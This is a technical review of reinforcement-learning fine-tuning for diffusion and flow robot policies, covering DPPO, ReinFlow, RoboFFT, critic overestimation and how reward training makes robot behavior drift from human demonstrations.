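# Fine-tuning diffusion robot policies with rewards, and drift from demonstrated behavior

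## How diffusion policies learn from demonstrations, and why rewards are added

A diffusion policy is a robot controller that starts with random numbers and refines them, over several steps, into a short sequence of commands for the arm. It learns to do this from demonstrations, which are recordings of a person performing the task, usually by steering the robot remotely. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to robots that work from camera images and reported an average improvement of 46.9% over the best earlier methods across 15 tasks.

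Demonstrations alone seldom make a robot reliable, so researchers often add a second stage of training. The robot, or a simulation of it, attempts the task many times, a reward marks the attempts that went well, and reinforcement learning makes the behavior behind them more likely. This usually raises success rates, but it also moves the robot's behavior away from what people demonstrated. Drift is the general term for any change in behavior, helpful or harmful, relative to the demonstrations or to the policy before reward training.

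### Copying a demonstrator

The first stage is behavior cloning. A network receives what the robot observed at some moment of a demonstration and outputs an action, and training reduces the difference between that action and what the person did. The trained network is the base policy. This stage uses no reward, and it can work well. After training on 136 demonstrations, a policy from Chi and colleagues pushed a T-shaped block into place on a physical table in 95% of trials. Success rates were lower on their two-armed tasks. A policy trained on 284 demonstrations folded a shirt in 75% of trials, and one trained on 210 used a hand-cranked egg beater successfully in 55%.

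More demonstrations don't necessarily help if the operators are less skilled. On a simulated two-armed task called Transport, one version of the policy averaged 82% success when it learned from 200 demonstrations by proficient operators, but 46% when it learned from 300 by operators of mixed skill. *π_RL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turns to rewards because expert demonstrations take a lot of labor and their quality limits what a policy trained only on them can do.

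Even with good demonstrations, small errors can compound. Suppose a robot told to open the middle one of several drawers moves its gripper a centimeter too high. The camera image now looks a little unlike anything in the demonstrations, so the next action is a little worse, and the image after that is even less familiar. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic statement of this problem. If a policy errs with probability ε in the situations the demonstrator encountered, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps on its own. With one error per thousand steps and a task of 300 steps, that bound allows up to 90 mistakes per attempt, compared with an average of 0.3 if the errors were isolated.

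Their remedy, DAgger, has the demonstrator label the right action in situations the robot itself got into. Mistakes then grow only in proportion to T, if the demonstrator could have recovered from them quickly. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions such as this one, no algorithm beats the quadratic rate in the worst case, even if it can query the demonstrator.

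These results count each action as right or wrong, which suits a choice between buttons better than the motion of an arm. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that the worst case is worse for continuous actions. It proves that the error of a smooth, deterministic copy can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the physical system damps disturbances by itself. In simulations of a system designed to be hard in this way, plain regression strayed badly, a diffusion policy strayed less, and executing actions in chunks of four or eight helped further. The choice of policy therefore matters, but where the physical system can be unstable, no method that learns from demonstrations alone avoids the exponential growth.

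### One action, step by step

The drawer robot's diffusion policy begins with an observation, o: the last few camera images plus readings of the arm's own position. It then draws a block of Gaussian noise, aₙ, with one random number for every command at every moment of the action chunk, the short sequence of future actions that the policy generates together. At this point the chunk is meaningless. The policy then applies n denoising steps, counting down from n to 0. In the form that Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, use, with the observation written in, each step computes

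aₖ₋₁ = αₖ · (aₖ − βₖ · ε(o, aₖ, k)) + σₖ · z

Here ε is the trained network's estimate of the noise still present in the chunk, and the step subtracts a portion of it. The numbers αₖ, βₖ and σₖ come from a fixed schedule, and z is fresh Gaussian noise. Each step therefore draws from a Gaussian whose mean is the cleaned-up chunk, αₖ · (aₖ − βₖ · ε), and whose variance is σₖ². Only the mean depends on the network. After the last step, a₀ is the finished chunk.

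The training algorithm picks a demonstrated chunk and a random step k, adds the amount of noise for that step, and has the network predict the noise. The loss is the squared error of the prediction. Training doesn't require simulating the whole denoising process.

The robot executes only part of the chunk, then observes again and generates a new chunk from new noise. Executing very few steps at a time can make the arm jitter, because successive chunks may follow different plans, but executing many makes the robot react late when something moves. Chi and colleagues found that eight steps worked best for most of their tasks.

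The last term of the equation is optional. When σₖ is above zero, sampling is stochastic, so two runs from the same starting noise produce different chunks. Setting σₖ to zero makes sampling deterministic, so the observation and the starting noise determine the action. Deterministic sampling also needs fewer steps. Chi and colleagues trained with 100 denoising steps but ran the physical robot with 10, which took a tenth of a second on a gaming graphics card. With either kind of sampling, training matches the policy's actions to the demonstrators' only when the starting noise is Gaussian, as Wagenmaker and colleagues point out. If the noise is chosen some other way, the robot may behave differently even though the network's weights have not changed.

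A flow policy replaces the noise estimate with a learned velocity field, which gives the direction and speed at which a partly formed action should move at each moment between noise and finished action. It generates an action by following that field in small steps, normally without adding noise along the way. *FlowRL* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats diffusion and flow policies together because either network's output can be converted into the other's. Flow policies matter in practice because the π series of vision-language-action models generates actions this way. These models are large networks that map camera images and a written instruction to robot actions.

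Researchers disagree about why diffusion policies work better than policies that predict an action directly. The usual explanation is that diffusion policies can represent several ways of doing the same task. If some demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a policy limited to a single bell curve may average the two and head for the middle, as Nahim, Khan and Ju (2026) describe in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, tested this explanation on 28 benchmarks by comparing flow policies with the same networks trained by plain regression, and found little difference outside tasks that demand high precision. On one such task, Tool Hang, the flow policy succeeded 80% of the time with random starting noise, 78% with the noise set to zero, and 76% when it executed the average of 64 sampled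 actions. If the policy had been choosing between distinct routes, averaging should have made it fail much more often. Pan and colleagues instead credit the combination of step-by-step refinement and noise during training, which tends to keep actions plausible when the observation is unfamiliar. If they are right, many base policies produce less varied actions in any one situation than the usual explanation suggests, so fine-tuning with rewards has fewer behaviors to reinforce.

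### What a reward adds

In reinforcement learning, the state is the robot's situation, which the policy can access only through its observation. For a diffusion policy, the action is the part of the chunk that the robot executes. Each action receives a reward, which is a number, and the return is the sum of rewards from some moment to the end of the attempt. Later rewards usually count for less, so the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, with γ a little below one.

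Many manipulation tasks use a sparse success reward. If the task is to open a drawer, the reward is 1 at the end of an attempt if the drawer is open and 0 in every other case. This kind of reward is easy to specify. In *From Prior to Pro*, Sun and Song (2026) had an operator watch each attempt by their physical robots and mark it as a success or a failure. But a single reward at the end doesn't show which of the many action chunks before it contributed to the result.

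The advantage of an action is the expected return after taking it in a given state, minus the expected return from that state when the policy acts as it normally does. Suppose the robot, with its gripper in front of the middle handle, normally succeeds 40% of the time, but would succeed 70% of the time after one particular chunk of actions. Ignoring the discount, that chunk has an advantage of 0.3. Nobody knows these expected returns exactly, so many methods train a critic, a network that estimates the expected return of an action in a given state. Some critics estimate only the expected return from the state, and the method compares that with the return the robot actually got.

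Fine-tuning with rewards can improve performance substantially. Sun and Song started with a policy trained on 50 demonstrations that had a 45% success rate on the simulated Tool Hang task, and raised success above 90% after roughly 2,000 further attempts. Behavior cloning alone cannot use those attempts, because nobody demonstrated them and many failed.

### The missing probability

Policy-gradient methods use an advantage in the most direct way, by making actions with a positive advantage more probable and the rest less probable. To do this, they need a formula for the probability of an action given the observation (strictly a probability density, since actions are continuous). Older policies have such a formula. Many of them output the mean and spread of a single bell curve, from which the probability of any action is easy to calculate. A diffusion policy has no such formula for its final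 action, and Gao and colleagues consider this the main reason that reinforcement learning on such policies is hard.

With stochastic sampling, the trouble is that many different paths through the denoising steps can end in the same chunk. The probability of the chunk is the sum over all of them:

p(a₀ | o) = ∫ p(aₙ) · p(aₙ₋₁ | aₙ, o) ⋯ p(a₀ | a₁, o) da₁ ⋯ daₙ

Every factor under the integral is a simple bell curve, but the integral is hard to compute because a neural network produces each curve's mean. For a chunk of eight commands with seven numbers each and ten denoising steps, the integral runs over 560 dimensions.

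Deterministic sampling removes the sum over paths, but the probability of an action is still hard to compute because it depends on how strongly the network stretches or squeezes the space of noise on its way to that action. The exact calculation requires solving a differential equation while tracking that stretching, which *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Policies for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes as too computationally demanding for a robot that learns while it acts. Chen and colleagues add that the result is inaccurate with only a few denoising steps. They also note that deterministic steps add no variation of their own, which is a problem because reinforcement learning depends on trying variations.

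Training can avoid probabilities by adjusting the network to raise a critic's estimate of the finished action's value. That means passing the correction backward through every denoising step, which *Dichotomous Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) describes as computationally demanding and unstable. The lack of a formula for the finished action's probability also makes drift hard to measure, because KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, compares these probabilities. However, the probability of each single denoising step can be computed, as Ren, Lidard and colleagues (2024) stress in *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization*.

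### Three kinds of drift

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, built the drawer task in simulation. The robot has to open the middle drawer by at least 54 mm, and the drawer above it is already partly open. Their base policy succeeded in 17.2% of runs. In another 14.1%, it pulled the upper drawer further out instead, and the remaining runs failed in other ways. Rewards can change this behavior in three distinct ways.

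The robot may start to do things no demonstrator would do. Suppose it discovers that it can lever the drawer open by wedging a finger into the gap above the drawer front. This earns the same reward as a clean pull on the handle, so training reinforces it. Levering the drawer open is an out-of-distribution action, meaning one that is very unlikely in that situation based on the demonstrations.

Drift can also change how often the robot makes certain movements, even when each movement still looks ordinary. Luo and colleagues trained their policy on scores from a reward model, a network that judges from camera images how well an attempt went. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the robot opened the upper drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. The base policy already produced both outcomes, so no one could detect the change from a single video of either. Luo and colleagues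 found it by counting outcomes over 512 starting conditions.

Finally, the robot may reach states the demonstrations never covered. Suppose it learns to pull on a cabinet a little harder than the average demonstrator, though never harder than the most forceful one, and one day the whole cabinet tips forward. None of its actions was unusual, but the base policy has no example of what to do next. It will still output a motion, probably a smooth and plausible one of the kind Pan and colleagues describe, but that motion may not be right for a tipping cabinet. Compounding errors can cause this kind of drift without any reward. Rewards add another cause, because they can train the robot to seek out such states whenever these lead to a higher return.

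These kinds of drift can occur together. For example, a robot that levers a drawer open will probably also end up in an unfamiliar state. But a test for one kind can miss another. If a robot pulls on the upper drawer in a normal way, checking every action against the demonstrations would find nothing wrong.

Drift is not bad in itself. A policy that never departed from its base would still open the right drawer in 17.2% of runs. When Luo and colleagues rewarded actual completion of the task instead of the reward model's score, success rose by 13.9 points and upper-drawer failures barely changed. That improvement is also drift, and it is desirable. Behavior absent from the demonstrations can help too. Even without rewards, one of Chi and colleagues' policies picked up a mug it had dropped and tried again, which no demonstration had shown. Changing how often a policy takes its existing actions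 cannot produce an action that the base policy never generates. Sun and Song want fine-tuning to stay mostly within what the base policy already does, but they found reason to relax this rule because a penalty that pulls every action back toward the base policy also suppresses the corrections that would fix its failures.

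## Policy gradients through the denoising steps

In Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization (DPPO), Ren and colleagues (2024) fine-tune the base policy on reward alone, with no penalty for drift, and argue that its behavior stays natural anyway. The probability of the finished action is unavailable, so DPPO uses the probabilities of the individual denoising steps instead. Training makes the steps that led to a good outcome more probable.

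Parts of this idea were older. In 2023, Black and colleagues treated the denoising steps of a text-to-image model as a chain of decisions and tuned the model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. An image generator needs only one chain per image, but a robot starts a new chain for every action chunk, and each chunk changes what its cameras see next. The same year, Psenka and colleagues derived a policy gradient for diffusion policies but expected it to perform poorly, because the denoising steps multiply the number of decisions, which adds to the randomness that training has to average out. According to Ren and colleagues, almost all earlier work on diffusion policies relied on critics instead.

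### Each denoising step as a decision

DPPO nests one decision process inside another. The outer process is the task itself, in which the robot observes o, executes a chunk a₀, receives a reward and observes again. The inner process generates the chunk. Its state is the observation and the partly denoised chunk, (o, aₖ), and its action is the next, slightly cleaner chunk, aₖ₋₁. The intermediate steps earn no reward. When the chain reaches a₀, the robot executes the chunk, receives any reward that follows, and starts a new chain from fresh noise. In Square, a simulated task in which the robot fits a square nut over a rod, an attempt of 400 time steps contains 100 chunks of four actions. With 20 denoising steps per chunk, the policy makes 2,000 decisions.

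Each decision is a draw from that step's bell curve, so its log-probability is

log p(aₖ₋₁ | aₖ, o) = −‖aₖ₋₁ − μₖ‖² / (2σₖ²) + constant

μₖ is the curve's mean and σₖ is its spread. The algorithm stores every intermediate chunk during an attempt, so it can later calculate how probable each step was and how changing the network's weights would affect that probability. Moving μₖ toward the chunk that the sampler drew makes that step more probable. DPPO moves μₖ toward that chunk if the outcome was better than expected, and away from it if the outcome was worse.

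The method doesn't need the integral over all denoising paths, which remains unsolved. The reward depends on a path only through the finished chunk, and sampling many paths already averages over the different ways of reaching it. *ReinFlow* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proves the general result that the gradient of the whole path's log-probability, weighted by the advantage of the final action, averages to the gradient of the expected return. Ren and colleagues also tried to do without the trick by estimating the finished action's probability from the differential equation. That version improved the performance of a simulated hopping robot but did not outperform DPPO, and its success rate fell to zero on a task of moving a soda can into a bin.

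### The update

After each batch of attempts, PPO computes a ratio ρ for every stored denoising step. The ratio is the step's probability under the network in training, divided by its probability under the network that collected the batch. Training then maximizes the average of

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where A is the advantage and "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. Ren and colleagues set ε to 0.01 in many of their experiments. At that setting, a step with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 1%, and a step with a negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by 1%. The reason for this caution is that the advantages describe the policy that collected the batch, and they become less accurate as the new policy moves away from it.

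All the denoising steps of a chunk share that chunk's outcome. DPPO calculates the advantage using an estimate of the expected return that depends only on the robot's state. It then multiplies the advantage by a denoising discount, γᵏ for the step that produces aₖ. This γ is separate from the one that discounts future rewards. The last step counts in full, and the noisier ones before it count less. With a discount of 0.9 and ten trained steps, the earliest has 39% of the last one's weight. The exact value mattered little on manipulation tasks, although 0.5 slowed learning on simulated locomotion. The choice of return estimate mattered more. When Ren and colleagues made the estimate depend on the nearly finished action as well, the hopping robot learned faster but performance on the harder tasks was worse.

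DPPO can also leave the early denoising steps unchanged. It keeps the original network frozen for those steps and trains a copy for the rest. In the Robomimic experiments, a set of simulated manipulation tasks that includes Square, policies with exact object positions as input used 20 steps, and Ren and colleagues trained the last ten. Training only three tended to lower the final success rate, but memory use grew in proportion to the number of trained steps. Policies that worked from camera images learned with 100 steps but generated actions with five, all of which were fine-tuned. These policies sampled with noise during fine-tuning and without it in evaluation. The frozen steps still perform the coarse part of the denoising, but they tie the result only weakly to the base policy, because the trained steps receive that rough action chunk as input and nothing in the objective limits how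 far they move it.

The noise schedule normally shrinks σₖ to about 0.0001 by the last step, which leaves almost no variation to learn from. DPPO therefore sets a floor on the sampling noise, typically between 0.01 and 0.1. In Robomimic the demonstrated commands range from 0 to 1, so a floor of 0.1 is a tenth of that range. On Square, training collapsed when the floor was lower. DPPO applies a second floor, also 0.1, when calculating probabilities. The gradient of the formula above contains 1/σₖ², which equals 100 million when σₖ is 0.0001 but only 100 when it is 0.1, so this floor prevents enormous updates. If the sampling noise is below 0.1, the probability is calculated from a wider bell curve than the one the action came from, so the ratio is only approximate.

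DPPO worked well in simulation. With exact object positions as input, its success rate came close to 100% on lifting a cube and moving a can, and passed 90% on the two-armed Transport task. Ren and colleagues also used PPO to train a Gaussian policy, which outputs a single bell curve over actions. On Transport from camera images, the Gaussian policy stayed at 0% success, while DPPO passed 50%. On a furniture task, a policy first trained on only ten demonstrations reached 60% success after fine-tuning with DPPO.

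### What clipping limits

The clip compares the new policy with the one that collected the latest batch, and that reference is updated after every batch. The objective does not include the base policy, so even with the clip, small changes in a consistent direction can add up to unlimited drift.

Suppose each iteration moves the mean of one command, in one denoising step, by 0.001 in the same direction, on a scale from 0 to 1 and with a standard deviation of 0.1. This changes the probability of about two-thirds of the sampled actions by less than 1%, so clipping has little effect. After 200 iterations the mean has moved by 0.2, a fifth of the range the demonstrators used. The KL divergence between consecutive policies is only 0.00005 nats, but the divergence from the base policy is now 2 nats. That is 40,000 times as large because the divergence grows with the square of the distance.

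Clipping doesn't strictly bound a single update. It removes the incentive to push a sample's probability ratio between the new and previous policies further past the limit, but updates that serve other samples can still push it there. Ren and colleagues tune ε so that clipping affects 10 to 20% of the samples in a batch. Their code also stops updating on a batch when the KL divergence from the previous policy reaches 1 nat, but they report that training never triggered this rule.

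### Does exploration stay near the demonstrations?

If DPPO keeps a robot close to demonstrated behavior, something other than clipping must be responsible. Ren and colleagues point to how a diffusion policy explores, which they say is why DPPO needs no penalty. A Gaussian policy adds noise to a finished action, and the noise remains as jitter. A diffusion policy adds noise during denoising. The later steps have learned to turn noisy chunks into ones that resemble the demonstrations, so they smooth the noise into a coherent variation of the whole movement.

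Ren and colleagues illustrated the idea with a simulated arm that has to cross a table without touching obstacles. They trained policies on three subsets of the demonstrations, each with two distinct routes, and then rewarded them only for reaching the far side by the topmost route. In the first iteration of fine-tuning, DPPO's paths spread out around the demonstrated routes. The Gaussian policy's paths were less orderly, especially on one of the subsets, and the paths of a policy that mixes several Gaussians covered less ground. A second comparison is more informative because it used only diffusion policies. When they added noise only to the finished action instead of at every denoising step, the paths lost some of their structure, and learning on Square and the can task was slower.

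This is reasonable evidence about how exploration begins, but much weaker evidence about where training ends, since the paths come from the first iteration, when fine-tuning has barely changed the policy. The network's weights store the pull toward demonstrated actions, and fine-tuning changes the weights used for the later denoising steps. Ren and colleagues also tracked the actions at the point where the routes divide. The policy still refined its actions gradually after training, but the actions it produced converged as training went on. The reward was meant to cause this convergence, but it is also drift, because a policy that used to take either of two routes comes to prefer one. People had demonstrated the rewarded route, so the experiment could not show whether DPPO resists a reward for doing something else.

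Exploration also stays near the demonstrations only if the noise is small enough. For the furniture tasks, Ren and colleagues had to lower the floor on the sampling noise to 0.04, because with more noise the base policy never succeeded at the start of fine-tuning. If a base policy can assemble furniture without the noise but never with it, the noise is too large to produce useful variations of the demonstrations.

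Ren and colleagues also report drawbacks to preferring familiar actions. On the easier version of a lamp-assembly task, DPPO did slightly worse than the Gaussian policy, and they suspect that the task needed bolder exploration. Without any demonstrations, DPPO explored no better than the Gaussian policy. In a simulated kitchen with four chores, where many of the demonstrations covered only some of the chores, DPPO could end up completing only two or three of the four, depending on the random seed. They conclude that DPPO's way of exploring helps most when the demonstrations already include ways to succeed.

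### From simulation to a real table leg

The best-known evidence for leaving out the penalty comes from furniture assembly. The robot has to place a tabletop in the corner of a fixture, pick up a leg, insert it and screw it in. Ren and colleagues collected 50 demonstrations in simulation and fine-tuned policies there with 1,000 robots in parallel, giving a reward for each completed stage. They then ran each policy for 20 trials on a physical arm without further training. The person running the trials did not know which policy was in control.

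DPPO succeeded in 16 of the 20 trials. The Gaussian policy, which had reached 88% in simulation, moved jitterily and failed every time on the hardware. Ren and colleagues then retrained the Gaussian policy with an added behavior-cloning loss, which favors actions that are likely under the frozen base policy. This version reached 53% in simulation and 50% on the real arm.

Reward training produced a Gaussian policy that had an excellent success rate in simulation but was useless on a real robot. Adding a penalty to keep the policy close to the base policy closed most of the gap between simulation and hardware, but lowered simulated success by 35 percentage points. DPPO did better on the hardware than either Gaussian version without that drop in simulation, so a diffusion policy evidently didn't need the penalty on this task.

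It is harder to tell whether exploration near the demonstrations was the reason. The comparison covers one task, and the two policies differ in much more than how they explore, including the type of network. Ren and colleagues also added random noise to DPPO's actions during the simulated training, with a standard deviation of 0.03, to imitate an imperfect motor controller. They left it out for the Gaussian policy, which never succeeded when they included it. Training with disturbed actions probably prepares a policy for real hardware, and some of DPPO's advantage may come from that. Tolerating the noise is a strength of DPPO, but it is separate from staying close to the demonstrations. The experiment also didn't include DPPO with the behavior-cloning loss, which would have shown how a penalty affects a diffusion policy. With 20 trials each, the difference between DPPO's 16 successes and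 the penalized policy's 10 could be chance.

Success on hardware doesn't measure how closely a policy follows the demonstrations, and the fine-tuned policy improved partly by acting differently from the base policy. In one trial, the base policy pushed the leg down before lining it up with the hole, then let go, and the leg toppled over. The fine-tuned policy, starting from a similar misalignment, kept correcting the leg's position until it went in, and only then released it.

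Ren and colleagues say DPPO's main limitation is the amount of practice it needs. PPO learns from each batch and then discards it, so it needs many more attempts than methods that reuse old data. When Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared DPPO with newer alternatives in *RoboFFT*, they gave each method about 16 million simulated actions on Square. A single real robot executing ten actions per second would have to run nonstop for more than 18 days to collect that many.

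### Flow policies need a source of noise

DPPO's formula requires each denoising step to have a spread above zero, but a flow policy's steps are deterministic. This became a practical problem in 2025, as researchers tried to apply reinforcement learning to the π series of vision-language-action models. They have either added noise to the steps or replaced the probability in the formula with another quantity.

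ReinFlow adds noise and learns how much of it to add. Each step becomes

next chunk = current chunk + v · δ + σ · z

where v is the velocity from the flow policy, δ the size of the step, z fresh Gaussian noise, and σ the output of a small additional network. The probability of the noisy path is exact however few steps the policy takes, and even one will do. PPO trains both networks together. Zhang and colleagues then throw the noise network away, so the robot ends up with a deterministic policy again. Averaged over their manipulation tasks, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points, and training took 63% less time than DPPO across all tasks. All of these experiments took place in simulation.

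The amount of noise was the most important setting. On a simulated four-legged robot, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 left the policy near its starting performance. With noise above a certain threshold, the policy quickly found behavior that earned three times as much reward. Zhang and colleagues advise less noise for policies that work from camera images and for those that start weak, which fits Ren and colleagues' experience with furniture tasks.

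Chen and colleagues applied two such methods, Flow-Noise and Flow-SDE, to the π₀ and π₀.₅ models. Flow-Noise follows ReinFlow. Flow-SDE adds noise of a fixed strength and corrects the velocity to compensate, so in theory the policy keeps its original action distribution. It then uses DPPO's two nested decision processes. It makes only one randomly chosen denoising step noisy for each chunk and runs the others deterministically, which made training about twice as fast.

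The theoretical guarantee holds for infinitely small steps, but real policies take only a few, and Chen and colleagues found that adding noise to them can sharply lower their success rate. On one group of tasks, their base version of π₀ succeeded 65.2% of the time without noise, but only 46.6% with the strongest noise they tried. With a single denoising step, adding noise cut success from 63.8% to 9.4%. So exploration noise can move a flow policy away from demonstrated behavior well before any reward has had an effect. Yet after 100 training steps, the policy trained with the strongest noise reached 98.1% when it ran without noise, while the one trained with the weakest reached 73.1%.

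A policy that keeps learning while in use might not have the option of removing the noise at the end. *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the same kind of noisy steps as Flow-SDE but evaluates its policy with the noise left on, because that policy is meant to keep training with reinforcement learning.

Fine-tuning greatly improved the π models. On LIBERO, a standard set of simulated household manipulation tasks, Chen and colleagues trained π₀.₅ by behavior cloning on just 40 demonstrations, and it succeeded 77.1% of the time. Flow-Noise raised this to 98.3%, slightly above the 96.9% of a model trained on the full set of demonstrations. On another benchmark, where the robot had to carry out five instructions in a row, Flow-SDE improved success on the first instruction by 7 percentage points and success on all five by 25.7 points,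 so it seems to have reduced the compounding of errors. The gains carried over to new scenes and objects, though at lower success rates. Chen and colleagues found no significant improvement on tasks absent from training, and they infer that reinforcement learning mainly refined how the robot moves.

### Doing without a probability

Another line of work replaces the probability with the training loss of behavior cloning. Flow policy optimization, which McAllister and colleagues proposed in 2025, adds noise to an action the robot executed and measures how well the network predicts the way to remove that noise. A network that restores an action well usually also generates it often, so the method uses a drop in the loss as a proxy for a rise in probability. Yi and colleagues extended the method in 2026 as FPO++. Li and colleagues describe both works as dealing mainly with locomotion and mention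 no penalty in either for moving away from a base policy.

RoboFFT adapts the approach to manipulation, for diffusion and flow policies alike. Its substitute for PPO's ratio is

ρ = exp( α · (L_old − L_new) )

where L_old and L_new are the losses on the executed action before and after the change to the network, and α is a scaling factor that the researcher sets. The rest of PPO stays the same. Because the method never has to work through the chain of denoising steps, Li and colleagues measured updates 38 times as fast as DPPO's on four Robomimic tasks, and 1.5 times as fast as ReinFlow's. These figures leave out the time for collecting attempts. Success rates matched or exceeded those of the older methods, most clearly on the harder tasks with camera images.

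The substitute is rough because the loss corresponds to a bound on the log-probability, and the gap between the two can change during training. Li and colleagues compared their ratio with one calculated by ReinFlow's method for 2,048 action chunks per iteration. The rank correlation was only about 0.2, so the two ratios often differed on which actions had become more probable. The numerical error fell below 5% for at least nine in ten chunks near the end of training, but RoboFFT clips its ratio at 2% in these experiments, so an error of a few percent can exceed the whole permitted change. Clipping is therefore an even weaker indicator of drift here than in DPPO, since the clipped ratio only loosely tracks the real change in probability.

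### Which methods keep a tie to the base policy

Chen and colleagues use PPO's clipped objective, with no penalty for moving away from the base policy. They freeze the vision-language part of the model and train only the 300 million parameters, out of 3.3 billion, that generate actions. This protects what the model has learned about images and instructions but leaves its movements free to change. On a pick-and-place benchmark, they added a small reward for having the object attached to the gripper, partly to discourage the robot from throwing things. This suggests that they did not rely on natural behavior emerging by itself.

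ReinFlow offers an optional penalty on the distance between actions that two policies generate from the same starting noise. Zhang and colleagues say it keeps the policy close to the one from before fine-tuning, but their algorithm computes it against the policy from the previous iteration. Much like clipping, this would slow drift without limiting the total. They leave the penalty off by default and consider it generally unnecessary. On a simulated humanoid, weakening it let the policy move away from its behavior-cloning level and earn much more reward. That is a good reason to allow drift when only reward matters, but a walking simulation scored by reward doesn't test whether the resulting movements would be acceptable near people or fragile objects.

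Li and colleagues, by contrast, used several methods to keep the policy close to a reference policy. For the harder simulated tasks, the diffusion version of their method also trains the current policy to imitate a frozen copy of the policy with the best success rate so far. This copy is initially the base policy and is replaced whenever a newer policy does at least as well in evaluation. This guards against losing a skill but permits any drift that doesn't lower the success rate. On Square, it made results a little more consistent between runs but hardly changed the average. When fine-tuning π₀, Li and colleagues also used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.5, compared with 0 in the comparison runs of Chen and colleagues' method, but they don't specify which policy the penalty is measured against.

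Their work on physical robots is the most directly relevant. After a first phase of reinforcement learning on stored data, they combined the robot's new attempts with the original 50 human demonstrations and trained the policy to imitate both. They said this was meant to reduce drift before the policy practiced further. Success at picking up a toy eggplant rose from 12 of 20 trials to 20 of 20. Plain behavior cloning with the same amount of data reached 14, so much of the improvement came from the reward. But because training included the demonstrations, the result isn't evidence that policy gradients can work without them.

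Li and colleagues also examined how fine-tuning changed the policy's actions. They took the states from one successful attempt at the Square task and had the policies from before and after fine-tuning each generate 64 action chunks per state from the same starting noise. While grasping, carrying and aligning the nut, the fine-tuned policy produced less varied actions, and a separately trained critic scored them higher. Ideally, a reward narrows the policy to better actions, but the narrowing could also mean that the policy has lost alternatives it may need in other situations. Li and colleagues note that their analysis cannot determine whether it kept all the useful ones.

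## Training on a critic's estimates, and how unfamiliar actions get in

DPPO needs fresh attempts for every round of training, but a critic can learn from the same recordings many times, whether they are demonstrations, failed attempts or data from an older version of the policy. The risk is that training may find actions whose value the critic overestimates, so a higher estimate doesn't always mean the policy's actions have improved. The overestimated actions are often ones that nobody demonstrated and the robot has never tried.

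### How a critic learns from recordings

A recorded attempt is a series of transitions. Each one contains an observation o, the action a that followed, the reward r, and the next observation o′. The critic Q(o, a) outputs an expected return, and training moves that output toward the target

r + γ · Q(o′, a′)

where a′ is an action that the current policy generates for o′. The target adds one real reward to the critic's own estimate of everything that comes later. Suppose the drawer robot's last chunk opens the drawer and earns a reward of 1. The attempt is over, so the estimate for that chunk simply moves toward 1. The target for the chunk before it is γ times this new estimate, and the same calculation continues back to the start of the attempt. A single reward at the end can therefore give a value to every earlier chunk.

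The recordings contain o, a, r and o′, but not a′. If the policy generates an a′ unlike anything in the recordings, the critic's output for it is little more than a guess. In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm learns from a fixed set of recordings and makes no new attempts. Wang, Hunt and Zhou (2022) explain in *Diffusion Policies as an Expressive Policy Class for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that simple methods typically end up preferring unfamiliar actions with overestimated values in this setting. If the robot could try such an action, the poor result would enter the data and lower the estimate, but offline training adds no new results that could correct it.

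### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Even when a critic's estimates are correct on average, picking the action with the highest estimate tends to select one that is overestimated. Suppose the drawer robot has four candidate chunks, each with a 0.40 chance of leading to success, and the critic estimates those chances at 0.31, 0.43, 0.35 and 0.51. The estimates average 0.40, but a policy that picks the highest one will choose the fourth chunk, whose estimate is 0.11 too high, and will succeed no more often than if it had picked any of the others.

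This bias grows with the number of candidates. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest of four estimates is too high by 0.10 on average, the highest of ten by 0.15, and the highest of a hundred by 0.25.

The problem is worse where data are missing, because the critic's errors are larger there. For example, ten action chunks might have the same true value. Nine resemble the demonstrations, and their estimates have a standard error of 0.02. The tenth is unfamiliar, and its estimate has a standard error of 0.2. A random choice would pick the unfamiliar chunk 10% of the time, but choosing the highest estimate picks it about 44% of the time. When it is picked, its estimate is about 0.18 too high on average. Even if the unfamiliar chunk succeeded only 30% of the time and the others 40%, it would still be picked about a quarter of the time.

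The error also spreads to earlier actions. If a′ is always the chunk with the highest estimate, the inflated value becomes part of the target for the chunk before it. If γ is 0.99 and each chunk adds a bias of 0.1, estimates five chunks earlier are almost 0.5 too high.

A common remedy, which Wang and colleagues use, is to train two critics and put the lower estimate into the target. In the example with four candidates, this would reduce the average bias from 0.10 to about 0.03 if the critics' errors were independent. But both critics learn from the same recordings, so they may be wrong about the same unfamiliar action.

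### Gradients through the denoising chain

Diffusion-QL, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, uses the critic in the most direct way, by passing its slope backward through every denoising step. The slope shows which small change to a finished action would raise its estimated value. The full loss is

behavior-cloning loss − α · Q(o, a₀)

The first term rewards the policy for reproducing recorded actions, and α sets how much the critic counts against it.

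This method is highly vulnerable to overestimation by the critic. The critic's gradient can push actions away from the data, and only the behavior-cloning term counteracts this. Wang and colleagues tested the balance between the two on a toy problem whose recorded actions form four clusters in a plane. The trained policy placed a few actions near regions without data when it used two denoising steps, but stayed where the data were when it used 50. On tasks with a simulated hand, where human demonstrations cover only a narrow range of behavior, they had to give the critic less weight.

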